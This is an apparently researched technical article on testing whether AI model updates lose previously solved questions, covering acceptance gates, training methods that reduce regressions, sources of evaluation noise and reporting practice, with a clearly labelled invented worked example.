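This question matters most for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, because small losses can add up over many updates. Such a system usually has an acceptance gate, a check that each proposed change must pass before it replaces the current version.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) is a design for a program that invents its own tasks, and it has a strict rule for accepting updates. PowerPlay searches for a new task together with a change to the program. It accepts the pair only if the current program cannot solve the new task and the changed program can solve both it and every earlier task. This effectively gives losses infinite weight. To save time, PowerPlay can track which parts of the program each task uses and retest only the tasks that use the changed parts.

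Rejecting an update for any lost answer works when a program gives the same answer every time. A language model that solves each of 300 earlier tasks 99% of the time would solve all 300 on a retest only about 5% of the time, even if the model had not changed.

A September 2026 paper, *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), replaces the strict ban with a statistical gate. It concerns agents that improve by editing a document of instructions while the underlying language model stays the same. A program called SkillOpt proposes the edits. Its standard gate accepts any edit that raises the total score on a set of validation questions. SAGE uses the same proposals but a different gate:

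1. Run the agent on the same validation questions with the current document and with the edited one.
2. Count the gained and lost questions.
3. Check that the weighted gain is above zero, with a weight of at least 1.
4. Test whether luck could plausibly explain the result.
5. Check that the lost questions do not exceed a set share of those the agent solved before.

The gate keeps the current document if any of the last three checks fails.

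The test in step 4 extends McNemar's test to weighted losses. At a weight of 1, an edit breaks even when half of the changed questions are gains. At a weight of 2, two gains must pay for each loss, so the break-even share is two thirds. In general,

break-even share of gains = weight / (1 + weight)

The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of gains if each changed question had exactly this chance of being a gain. At a weight of 1, five gains and three losses give p = 0.36. Eight gains and no losses give p = 0.004 at a weight of 1 and p = 0.039 at a weight of 2.

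With a weight of 1 and a 5% threshold, case A would pass this test easily, case B would pass with p = 0.03, and case C would fail with p = 0.10. These p-values are half of those given earlier because the test checks only for improvement. At a weight of 2, only case A would pass. Case B would also fail step 5 if the limit were 5%, because it loses 6.7% of the questions solved before the update.

Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four language models. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4. Of the questions the agent solved before an accepted edit, the loss rate is the share it no longer solved afterward.

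| Benchmark | Lost, standard gate | Lost, SAGE | Final score, standard gate | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 42.8% | 0% | 32.9 | 45.1 |
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 36.5% | 0% | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing) | 16.6% | 0% | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.7 | 84.2 |
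| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.6 | 72.9 |

SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Weighing gains against losses question by question, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gate helps most on noisy tasks, where the standard gate causes many losses, and does little on stable ones. The results on OfficeQA and LiveMath fit this conclusion, but the pattern is only approximate. The score rose more on ALFWorld than on SpreadsheetBench, even though the standard gate caused far fewer losses on ALFWorld.

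The zeros in the table don't on their own show that the gate works well, because a gate that rejects every edit also has a loss rate of 0%. The paper does not report how many edits SAGE accepted, the starting scores or the gate's settings. The researchers also did not rerun an unchanged document, so some of the 42.8% may be due to chance. The higher final scores are better evidence that the standard gate was accepting harmful edits. The significance test covers only one edit at a time, but the system reuses the same validation questions for many edits.

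### What a small gate accepts and rejects

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) does include the missing comparison with an unchanged system. The researchers built an agent that stores written skills in memory and revises them after failures. In their main experiment, the agent handled simulated customer requests for a shop, such as returns and exchanges. It learned from failures on 16 tasks, a gate checked each update on 12 others, and the researchers measured the results on 86 more.

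Accepted updates broke 4 of 42 tasks (9.5%) that the agent had previously solved on every attempt. When the researchers reran an identical version of the agent, it broke 25.9% of such tasks. With four attempts per task, an agent with a constant solve rate of 93% would break about that share if one failure counts as breaking a task.

The comparison shows that the accepted updates caused no visible damage beyond the ordinary variation between runs. It doesn't show that they made the agent more reliable than it would have been without them, because the gate had chosen them partly for their results on these same tasks.

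The updates the gate rejected broke tasks about as often as the identical rerun did. On so few tasks, two runs of an unchanged agent could differ by about 12 points in either direction. Of the 18 rejected updates, 17 fell within that range. Three of the 18 later did clearly better than the original memory on the 86 held-out tasks.

In another run, Yu and colleagues recorded the gate's verdicts but did not enforce them. The gate would have rejected two of the three updates because scores on its own tasks dropped by 10.4 and 6.2 points. Yet all three updated versions scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the original memory on the held-out tasks. In a run where the gate was enforced, the gain reached 17.4 points, then fell to 9.3 after the gate accepted a further change. Part of that fall may be noise, but a gate with a dozen tasks clearly offers little protection against rejecting good updates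 or accepting bad ones.

### When a gate helps

Whether a gate is worth having depends on how well it separates good updates from bad ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, state the condition under which the accepted updates improve a system on average:

share of good updates × chance of accepting one × average benefit > share of bad updates × chance of accepting one × average harm

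Suppose 40% of proposed updates are good, each good one adds three points, and each bad one removes three. Accepting everything would lose an average of 0.6 points per proposal. A gate that accepts 60% of the good updates and 20% of the bad ones turns this into a gain:

0.4 × 0.6 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.36 points per proposal

If 80% of the proposals were good, accepting everything would gain 1.8 points per proposal, and the same gate would reduce that to 1.3, even though it would still satisfy the condition. A gate improves on accepting everything only if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it blocks. This may explain why leaving the gate unenforced did no harm in the memory study, where all three proposals were good.

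Adding a second check makes the gate stricter. If each check accepts 20% of bad updates and their errors are independent, only 4% of bad updates will pass both. If the checks make the same mistakes, 20% will still pass. A second check helps most if it tests something the first misses.

### A floor for every category

A gate that looks at all the questions together can accept an update that ruins one subject. To prevent this, some gates set a floor for every category. Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, describe such a gate at the bank BMO, for an agent that checks the financial documents in mortgage applications. An update passes only if, in every category,

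new pass rate ≥ (1 − tolerance) × starting pass rate

Under the gate's 5% tolerance, a category that starts at 80% must stay at 76% or above. The starting rate is measured before the current series of updates. If the gate instead compared each update with the one before it, ten updates could each lower the rate by 5% and together lower it by 40%.

In one series of nine proposed updates, the floors blocked four that looked better than an existing version on total accuracy and cost. But the evidence for the 5% tolerance is weak. Final accuracy was 76.2% with a 5% tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no floors, so the 5% tolerance led by only three or four of the 210 test cases.

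Using many small categories also makes a false alarm more likely. The running example's 500 questions could be divided into ten subjects of 50, with ten toss-ups in each. If every model gets one attempt at each question and the tolerance is 5%, the unchanged model would fall below the floor in a given subject about 25% of the time, and in at least one of the ten about 94% of the time. Larger categories and repeated attempts reduce this risk.

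Shu and colleagues also kept a growing pool of solved cases, which they used to test new updates and to guide the rewriting of instructions. Over four rounds of updates, the pass rate on earlier cases fell from 85.7% to 70% without the pool, but stayed near 84% with it. The agent learned new cases about equally well either way. On cases that neither version had seen, the pool's advantage was only 3.3 points, which could be chance, so most of the benefit was on the kind of case the pool contained.

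### Skills that the gate does not test

A floor protects only the categories in the test. In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an agent repaired programs with several kinds of fault, one kind at a time, over 12 rounds. The gate accepted an update only if it improved repairs of the current kind of fault without harming repairs of any earlier kind. In each of the eight runs, the gate accepted only the first proposal, when there were no earlier kinds to test.

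Six of those eight updates lowered the agent's overall score. The new instruction raised the score on the kind of fault it came from by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.46 on a kind the agent had not yet encountered. The gate could not detect this drop because it had no tasks of that kind. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of self-improving systems, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that an update's acceptance score can rise while its correctness outside the acceptance test falls.

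Cheng and colleagues solved the problem by applying each new instruction only to the kind of fault it came from. With the same eight instructions, the average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82. An agent that never updated its memory averaged 0.78.

With the harm limited in this way, a looser gate also led to a higher final score than the strict one. In 27 further runs, the strict gate accepted 63 updates, none of which lowered the overall score, and the agent's final test score was 0.86. The looser gate accepted 287 updates, 11 of which lowered the overall score, but the final test score was 0.95. When every instruction applied to every task, the looser gate did worse than the strict one.

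These results relied on correct labels for each kind of fault. When the agent had to identify the kind of fault itself, much of the benefit disappeared. A change to a model's weights is also harder to confine than a written instruction, because it can affect every task. But a company that can still run the old model could send it questions from the categories in which the new one does worse.

### Training models to lose fewer questions

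Developers can also use training methods that reduce the number of lost answers. The table compares the same update with and without three of these methods.

| Method | Update and test | Lost, of all questions | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | ResNet-18 retrained, ImageNet | 6.4% → 2.4% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| Focal distillation | ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.9% → 2.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
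| Margin preserving training | ResNet-18 with added categories, ImageNet | 9.2% → 6.1% | 67.1% → 67.2% |
| MUSCLE | Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| MUSCLE | Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| MUSCLE | Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, GSM8K | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

In ordinary distillation, a new model learns to imitate another model's outputs, including its mistakes. Yan and colleagues introduced focal distillation, which gives extra weight to the training pictures that the old model labeled correctly. In their main experiments, those pictures counted six times as much as the others. Using only those pictures worked much worse.

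In the update to ResNet-50, focal distillation avoided losses on 2.0% of the pictures but also gave up gains on 2.5%. Under the decision rule, it is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a loss is more than about 1.25 times the benefit from a gain.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) addresses updates that add new categories to an image classifier. The method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores, only during training, so the model has to learn to recognize the old ones by a wider margin. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the model also learns from a second new model trained in the ordinary way. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the developer has to train two new models instead of one.

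MUSCLE, a method by Echterhoff and colleagues, trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to the new language model. When the adapted model predicts the next token of a training answer correctly, the training pulls it toward the new model's predictions, and otherwise toward the old model's.

This reduced losses by 40% for the update to Llama 2, where the old and new models were about equally accurate. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, perhaps because the adapter combined knowledge from both models. A more accurate model tends to lose fewer questions anyway. MUSCLE did little when the new model was much better than the old one. For Phi 1.5 on GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no losses, but there were few to prevent because the old model had solved only 3.4% of the problems.

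Qin and colleagues' method, ReMind, reduces lost answers within a single training run by having the model review problems it has already mastered. When the model solves a training problem on every attempt, ReMind may add the problem to a queue. At every fifth training step, problems from the queue replace up to 10% of the new ones. If the model again solves a problem on every attempt, the problem leaves the queue. Otherwise, the model learns from its mixed results and the problem goes to the back of the queue.

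Reviews made up only about 2% of the training problems and required no additional attempts. On eight benchmarks with images, average accuracy was 64.1% with the reviews and 60.3% without them, and the model lost fewer of the questions it had once solved. More than half of the improvement came from two mathematics benchmarks. Raising the share of reviews to 4% or 10% brought no further improvement, possibly because the reviews replaced too many new problems.

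## How should the comparison be run and reported?

For each model, the compute needed is roughly proportional to the number of questions times the number of attempts at each, so with a fixed amount of compute, more attempts mean fewer questions. A good plan is to start with as many different questions as possible, then add attempts when the questions run out or when the analyst needs to know which questions had changed results.

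### Two sources of noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in a benchmark result into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model's answers to the same question vary between attempts. Data noise arises from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have produced a different score. The two variances add up to the total. For a paired comparison with N questions and K attempts per model at each question,

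standard error = √((Q + A/K) / N)

A is the variance of a single answer to a given question, averaged over the questions and summed over both models. Q is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two models' solve rates.

Wang illustrates the effect with models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 questions. The table gives the smallest score difference that would be significant at the 5% level.

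| | One attempt | Many attempts, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing ignored | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the noise from questions that are easy or hard for both models, and averaging removes the noise from individual answers. Each step leaves the other source of noise in place, so the large improvement requires both. The true difference has to be about 3 to 6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

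Averaging over repeated attempts cannot remove data noise, because more attempts at the same questions provide no information about questions outside the test. Suppose two models each give the same answer every time they see a question. One is right on a random 50 of 100 true/false questions and the other on a random 52. Ten more attempts would give 50 and 52 again. But the models disagree on about 50 questions, and a lead of two among 50 disagreements could easily be reversed on another 100 questions.

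Data noise doesn't matter if the claim is only about the questions in the test, as with a driving exam whose questions are all published. NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance, so a report should state whether its margin of error covers only these questions or also similar ones.

In more than 100,000 comparisons between models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise once the results were paired. In one extreme case, two training runs from the same checkpoint were tested on SWE-bench Verified, and data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise. Averaging 36 attempts per question would therefore reduce the smallest detectable difference to about a quarter of what it is with one attempt.

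Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers. Miller gives the example of true/false questions whose solve rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature zero, every rate above 50% becomes 100% and every rate below it becomes 0%. The answers to each question no longer vary, but this triples the variance between questions, which averaging cannot reduce.

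Averaging also makes very small differences significant, so an analyst needs to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the budget allows B answers per model, so that N × K = B. The formula then becomes

standard error = √((K × Q + A) / B)

For a fixed total number of attempts, the uncertainty in the estimated net gain is lowest with one attempt per question. A new question is therefore always at least as useful for this estimate as another attempt at an old one.

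Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same when measuring the accuracy of single models on MMLU. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the measured sources of noise. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, but then could not reduce the error further. The plan based on measured noise could use the remaining budget to try other wordings of the prompt.

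Most benchmarks are small enough for a developer to reach that point, and counting gained and lost questions requires repeated attempts anyway. The attempts do not have to be spread evenly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, propose a few attempts at every question, followed by more where the results vary most:

attempts at a question = B × its standard deviation / sum of all the standard deviations

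Under this rule, a question with a solve rate of 50% gets five times as many attempts as one with a solve rate of 99%. The rule is designed for measuring one model's average, and it can fail in a comparison. If the old model solves a question three times out of three and the new one never does, neither model's results vary, so the rule assigns no further attempts. But the question is a likely loss, and three attempts per model are too few to confirm it. An analyst who uses the rule should add attempts on questions where the two models' results differ.

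Low variation between runs can also save money. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between repeated runs to calculate the margin of error, which shrinks if the runs mostly agree. With 1,100 answers per model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its margins were narrower than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 31%.

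### How many attempts, baseline runs and training seeds?

Extra attempts at each question quickly become less useful for estimating the net gain. Miller calculates that, when question difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts instead of one reduce the variance of a single model's score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Counting gains and losses takes more attempts. Xu and colleagues recalculated their results on the 1,163 near-toss-up problems using only some of the 128 attempts. The table shows losses for the model trained on its own correct solutions and for the frozen model.

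| Attempts used | Lost, trained model | Lost, frozen model | Trained model's losses per gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 7 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 83 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 95 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 128 | 106 | 5 | 0.71 |

Sixteen attempts were enough to show that training had caused losses, but not to measure the ratio of losses to gains precisely.

The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. Gains and losses come only from questions whose answers switch between right and wrong, while accuracy uses every question. Xu and colleagues estimate that counting gains and losses therefore takes about ten times as much data as accuracy does. In a pilot study, losses made up 42% of the changes under one training method and 54% under another. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 249 changed answers per method, but the pilot's 112 problems produced only 24. Even the 1,163 near-toss-ups produced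 only 233 to 255. Self-training changed only three to five answers on 200 ordinary MATH-500 questions, so the same comparison would take 10,000 to 17,000 such questions.

The no-change baseline also needs repeated evaluations. In the expansion test described earlier, the estimated false rate was unreliable with four evaluations of the untrained model and stable only with nine. A study of several training methods already has some of these evaluations, because it evaluates the same untrained model as the starting point for each method. But a study with three methods and a frozen control has only four. The number nine applies to one statistic on 60 problems, so other studies should report how much their own baseline varies.

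A researcher who claims that a training method works needs to repeat the training, but a customer choosing between two finished models doesn't need to know how another run would have turned out. The three runs of majority-vote training described earlier ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 losses per gain. Resampling the questions from the first run alone gave a 95% range of 0.46 to 0.79, which excludes both later results. The method that used correct solutions varied less between runs, from 0.45 to 0.74.

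Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds, meaning three runs with different random choices. Three seeds can reveal instability, but confirming a small effect takes far more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a model trained to reason in Greek, found that results varied more between seeds than between the training recipes it tested. It estimates that confirming a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. Other results, such as the share of reasoning written in Greek, were the same for every seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, likewise accepts a single seed for a speed measurement with many repetitions, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

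### Related questions

Questions about the same passage, translations of one problem, paraphrases of one request and repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treats each group of related items as a cluster. It draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, keeping all versions of a question together.

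The effect of clustering depends on how closely the questions are related. Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error of a model's score by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and by 88% on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Clustering can also make differences between models less certain. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Treating each subject as a cluster raised that number to six.

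### Settings to fix before the run

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, recommends using the same grader and scoring criteria for every model. Whether to use the same prompts is harder to decide, because identical prompts show what happens if a customer changes only the model, while prompts tuned for each model show each model's best performance. The guide also recommends recording every adjustment and its effect.

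Xu and Wu used identical prompts in their GPT comparisons and fixed the list of questions before collecting answers. They also kept every response, so other researchers can apply a different grader without paying for new answers, even after OpenAI retires the models. However, they tested the three models one after another over two weeks. Alternating requests between the models would be safer, because a temporary change in the service would affect all three.

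A final precaution is to run the procedure on a deliberately weakened model, for example one with a very low token limit, to check whether it can detect real losses. The no-change baseline cannot test this.

### An invented comparison from start to finish

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses an old model to process customer requests and is considering its successor. It draws 400 past requests at random, each from a different customer, to serve as the questions, and writes a program to grade the answers. Each model attempts each question 20 times under the same conditions. The old model then repeats the whole test to provide a baseline, which brings the total to 24,000 answers. The company counts a question as solved if more than half of the 20 attempts succeed.

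#### The net gain

Accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 1.1 points. The gain is 3.6 standard errors from zero, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The 95% confidence interval is 1.8 to 6.2 points. The company can say that the new model is probably better on requests of this kind.

Suppose A, the combined variance of a single answer from each model, is 0.08. With 20 attempts at each of 400 questions, prediction noise contributes √(0.08 / 20 / 400), or 0.3 points, to the standard error. The parts combine as squares, so a total standard error of 1.1 points leaves 1.05 points for data noise. Only prediction noise affects the estimate for these 400 questions alone, so the gain on them is 3.4 to 4.6 points, a much narrower range than for similar questions in general.

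Doubling the attempts to 40 would lower the standard error from 1.10 to only 1.08 points, while doubling the questions would lower it to 0.78. If the company had wrongly treated all 16,000 answers in the main comparison as independent, it would have calculated a standard error of 0.77 points from the existing data.

#### Gained and lost questions

After per-question tests with a false discovery rate of 5%, the company finds 38 questions reliably gained and 14 reliably lost, meaning that their solve rates rose or fell significantly, even if they did not cross 50%. With 52 of 400 questions flagged, the p-value limit is 0.0065. To meet it, a question with no correct answers out of 20 before the update must have at least 8 afterward, and a question with 10 must have at least 19. These are large changes, and on average no more than about 2.6 of the 52 flagged changes are false. The company can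 therefore say that the update breaks some requests.

The report cannot describe the other 348 questions as unchanged. For 290 of them, the data rule out a shift of more than 20 percentage points in either direction, but the results for the remaining 58 are inconclusive. For example, if both models solve a question 10 times out of 20, the true difference could be about 31 points either way.

If only the reliable changes are counted, the update passes the decision rule described earlier as long as a loss matters less than 38/14, or about 2.7, times as much as a gain.

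#### Retention

The old model solved 240 questions on its first run. The new model solved 228 of those (95%), while the old model solved 236 of them (98.3%) on a second run. The new model therefore lost 12 questions, compared with four when the old model was rerun.

Nine of the 12 lost questions are among the 14 reliable losses. The other three shifted only slightly across the 50% line, which luck could explain. The remaining five reliable losses did not cross the line, including a question that fell from 20 correct answers to 12.

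The gap between 95% and 98.3% retention is weaker evidence of damage than it looks. If the update and the rerun were equally likely to lose questions, their 16 losses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. More reruns of the old model could show whether 12 losses is unusual. If eight more reruns lost between two and seven questions each, 12 would be clearly unusual. If several lost 11 or 12, the lower retention would not be evidence of damage. The 14 reliable losses would still count, because they come from separate tests of each question.

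#### Checks that could change the verdict

So far, the new model appears to be better on average but to fail on some requests that used to work. The average improvement would be in doubt if the requests were related, for example if they came from only 40 customers. If the standard error were 86% larger, the bottom of the range would fall to zero. On MGSM, clustering raised the standard error of a single score by slightly more than 86%, though the effect on a difference between two models could be smaller.

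The second half depends on what went wrong in the lost questions. If a more lenient grader accepts the new model's answers to ten of the 14 lost questions, the company may be able to recover those requests by changing the software that reads the answers. The other four would still need to be fixed or sent to the old model.

The company's past requests are private, so memorized answers are unlikely. If it had used public questions, it would also have to test the gains on new ones. If it had used the same 400 requests to choose this model as the best of several, it would need to repeat the comparison on different requests.

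### What to report

Miller recommends publishing the difference between two models' scores with its standard error, its 95% range and the correlation between the models' results. Kotawala adds a ratio to this list, the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. A ratio above 1 means the test had enough questions, and in the invented comparison it is about 1.7. For a single pair of models, the ratio contains the same information as the p-value, but it shows more directly whether the test was large enough.

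For individual questions, Xu and Wu report the equivalent and inconclusive shares as well as the reliable gains and losses. Without the inconclusive share, a reader could mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of change. The table below combines these recommendations, using the invented figures.

| Item to report | Invented comparison |
|---|---|
| Questions / independent clusters | 400 / 400 |
| Attempts per question, each model | 20 |
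| Prompts, grader and token limit | identical for both models |
| Reruns of the old model | 1 |
| Training seeds | not needed: two finished models |
| Candidates tested on these questions | 1 |
| Accuracy | 60% → 64% |
| Difference (standard error), 95% range | +4.0 (1.1), 1.8 to 6.2 points |
| Questions in the test / questions needed | 1.7 |
| Reliably gained / reliably lost | 38 / 14 |
| Equivalent within 20 points / inconclusive | 290 / 58 |
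| Retention, new model | 228 of 240 (95%) |
| Retention, old model run again | 236 of 240 (98.3%) |
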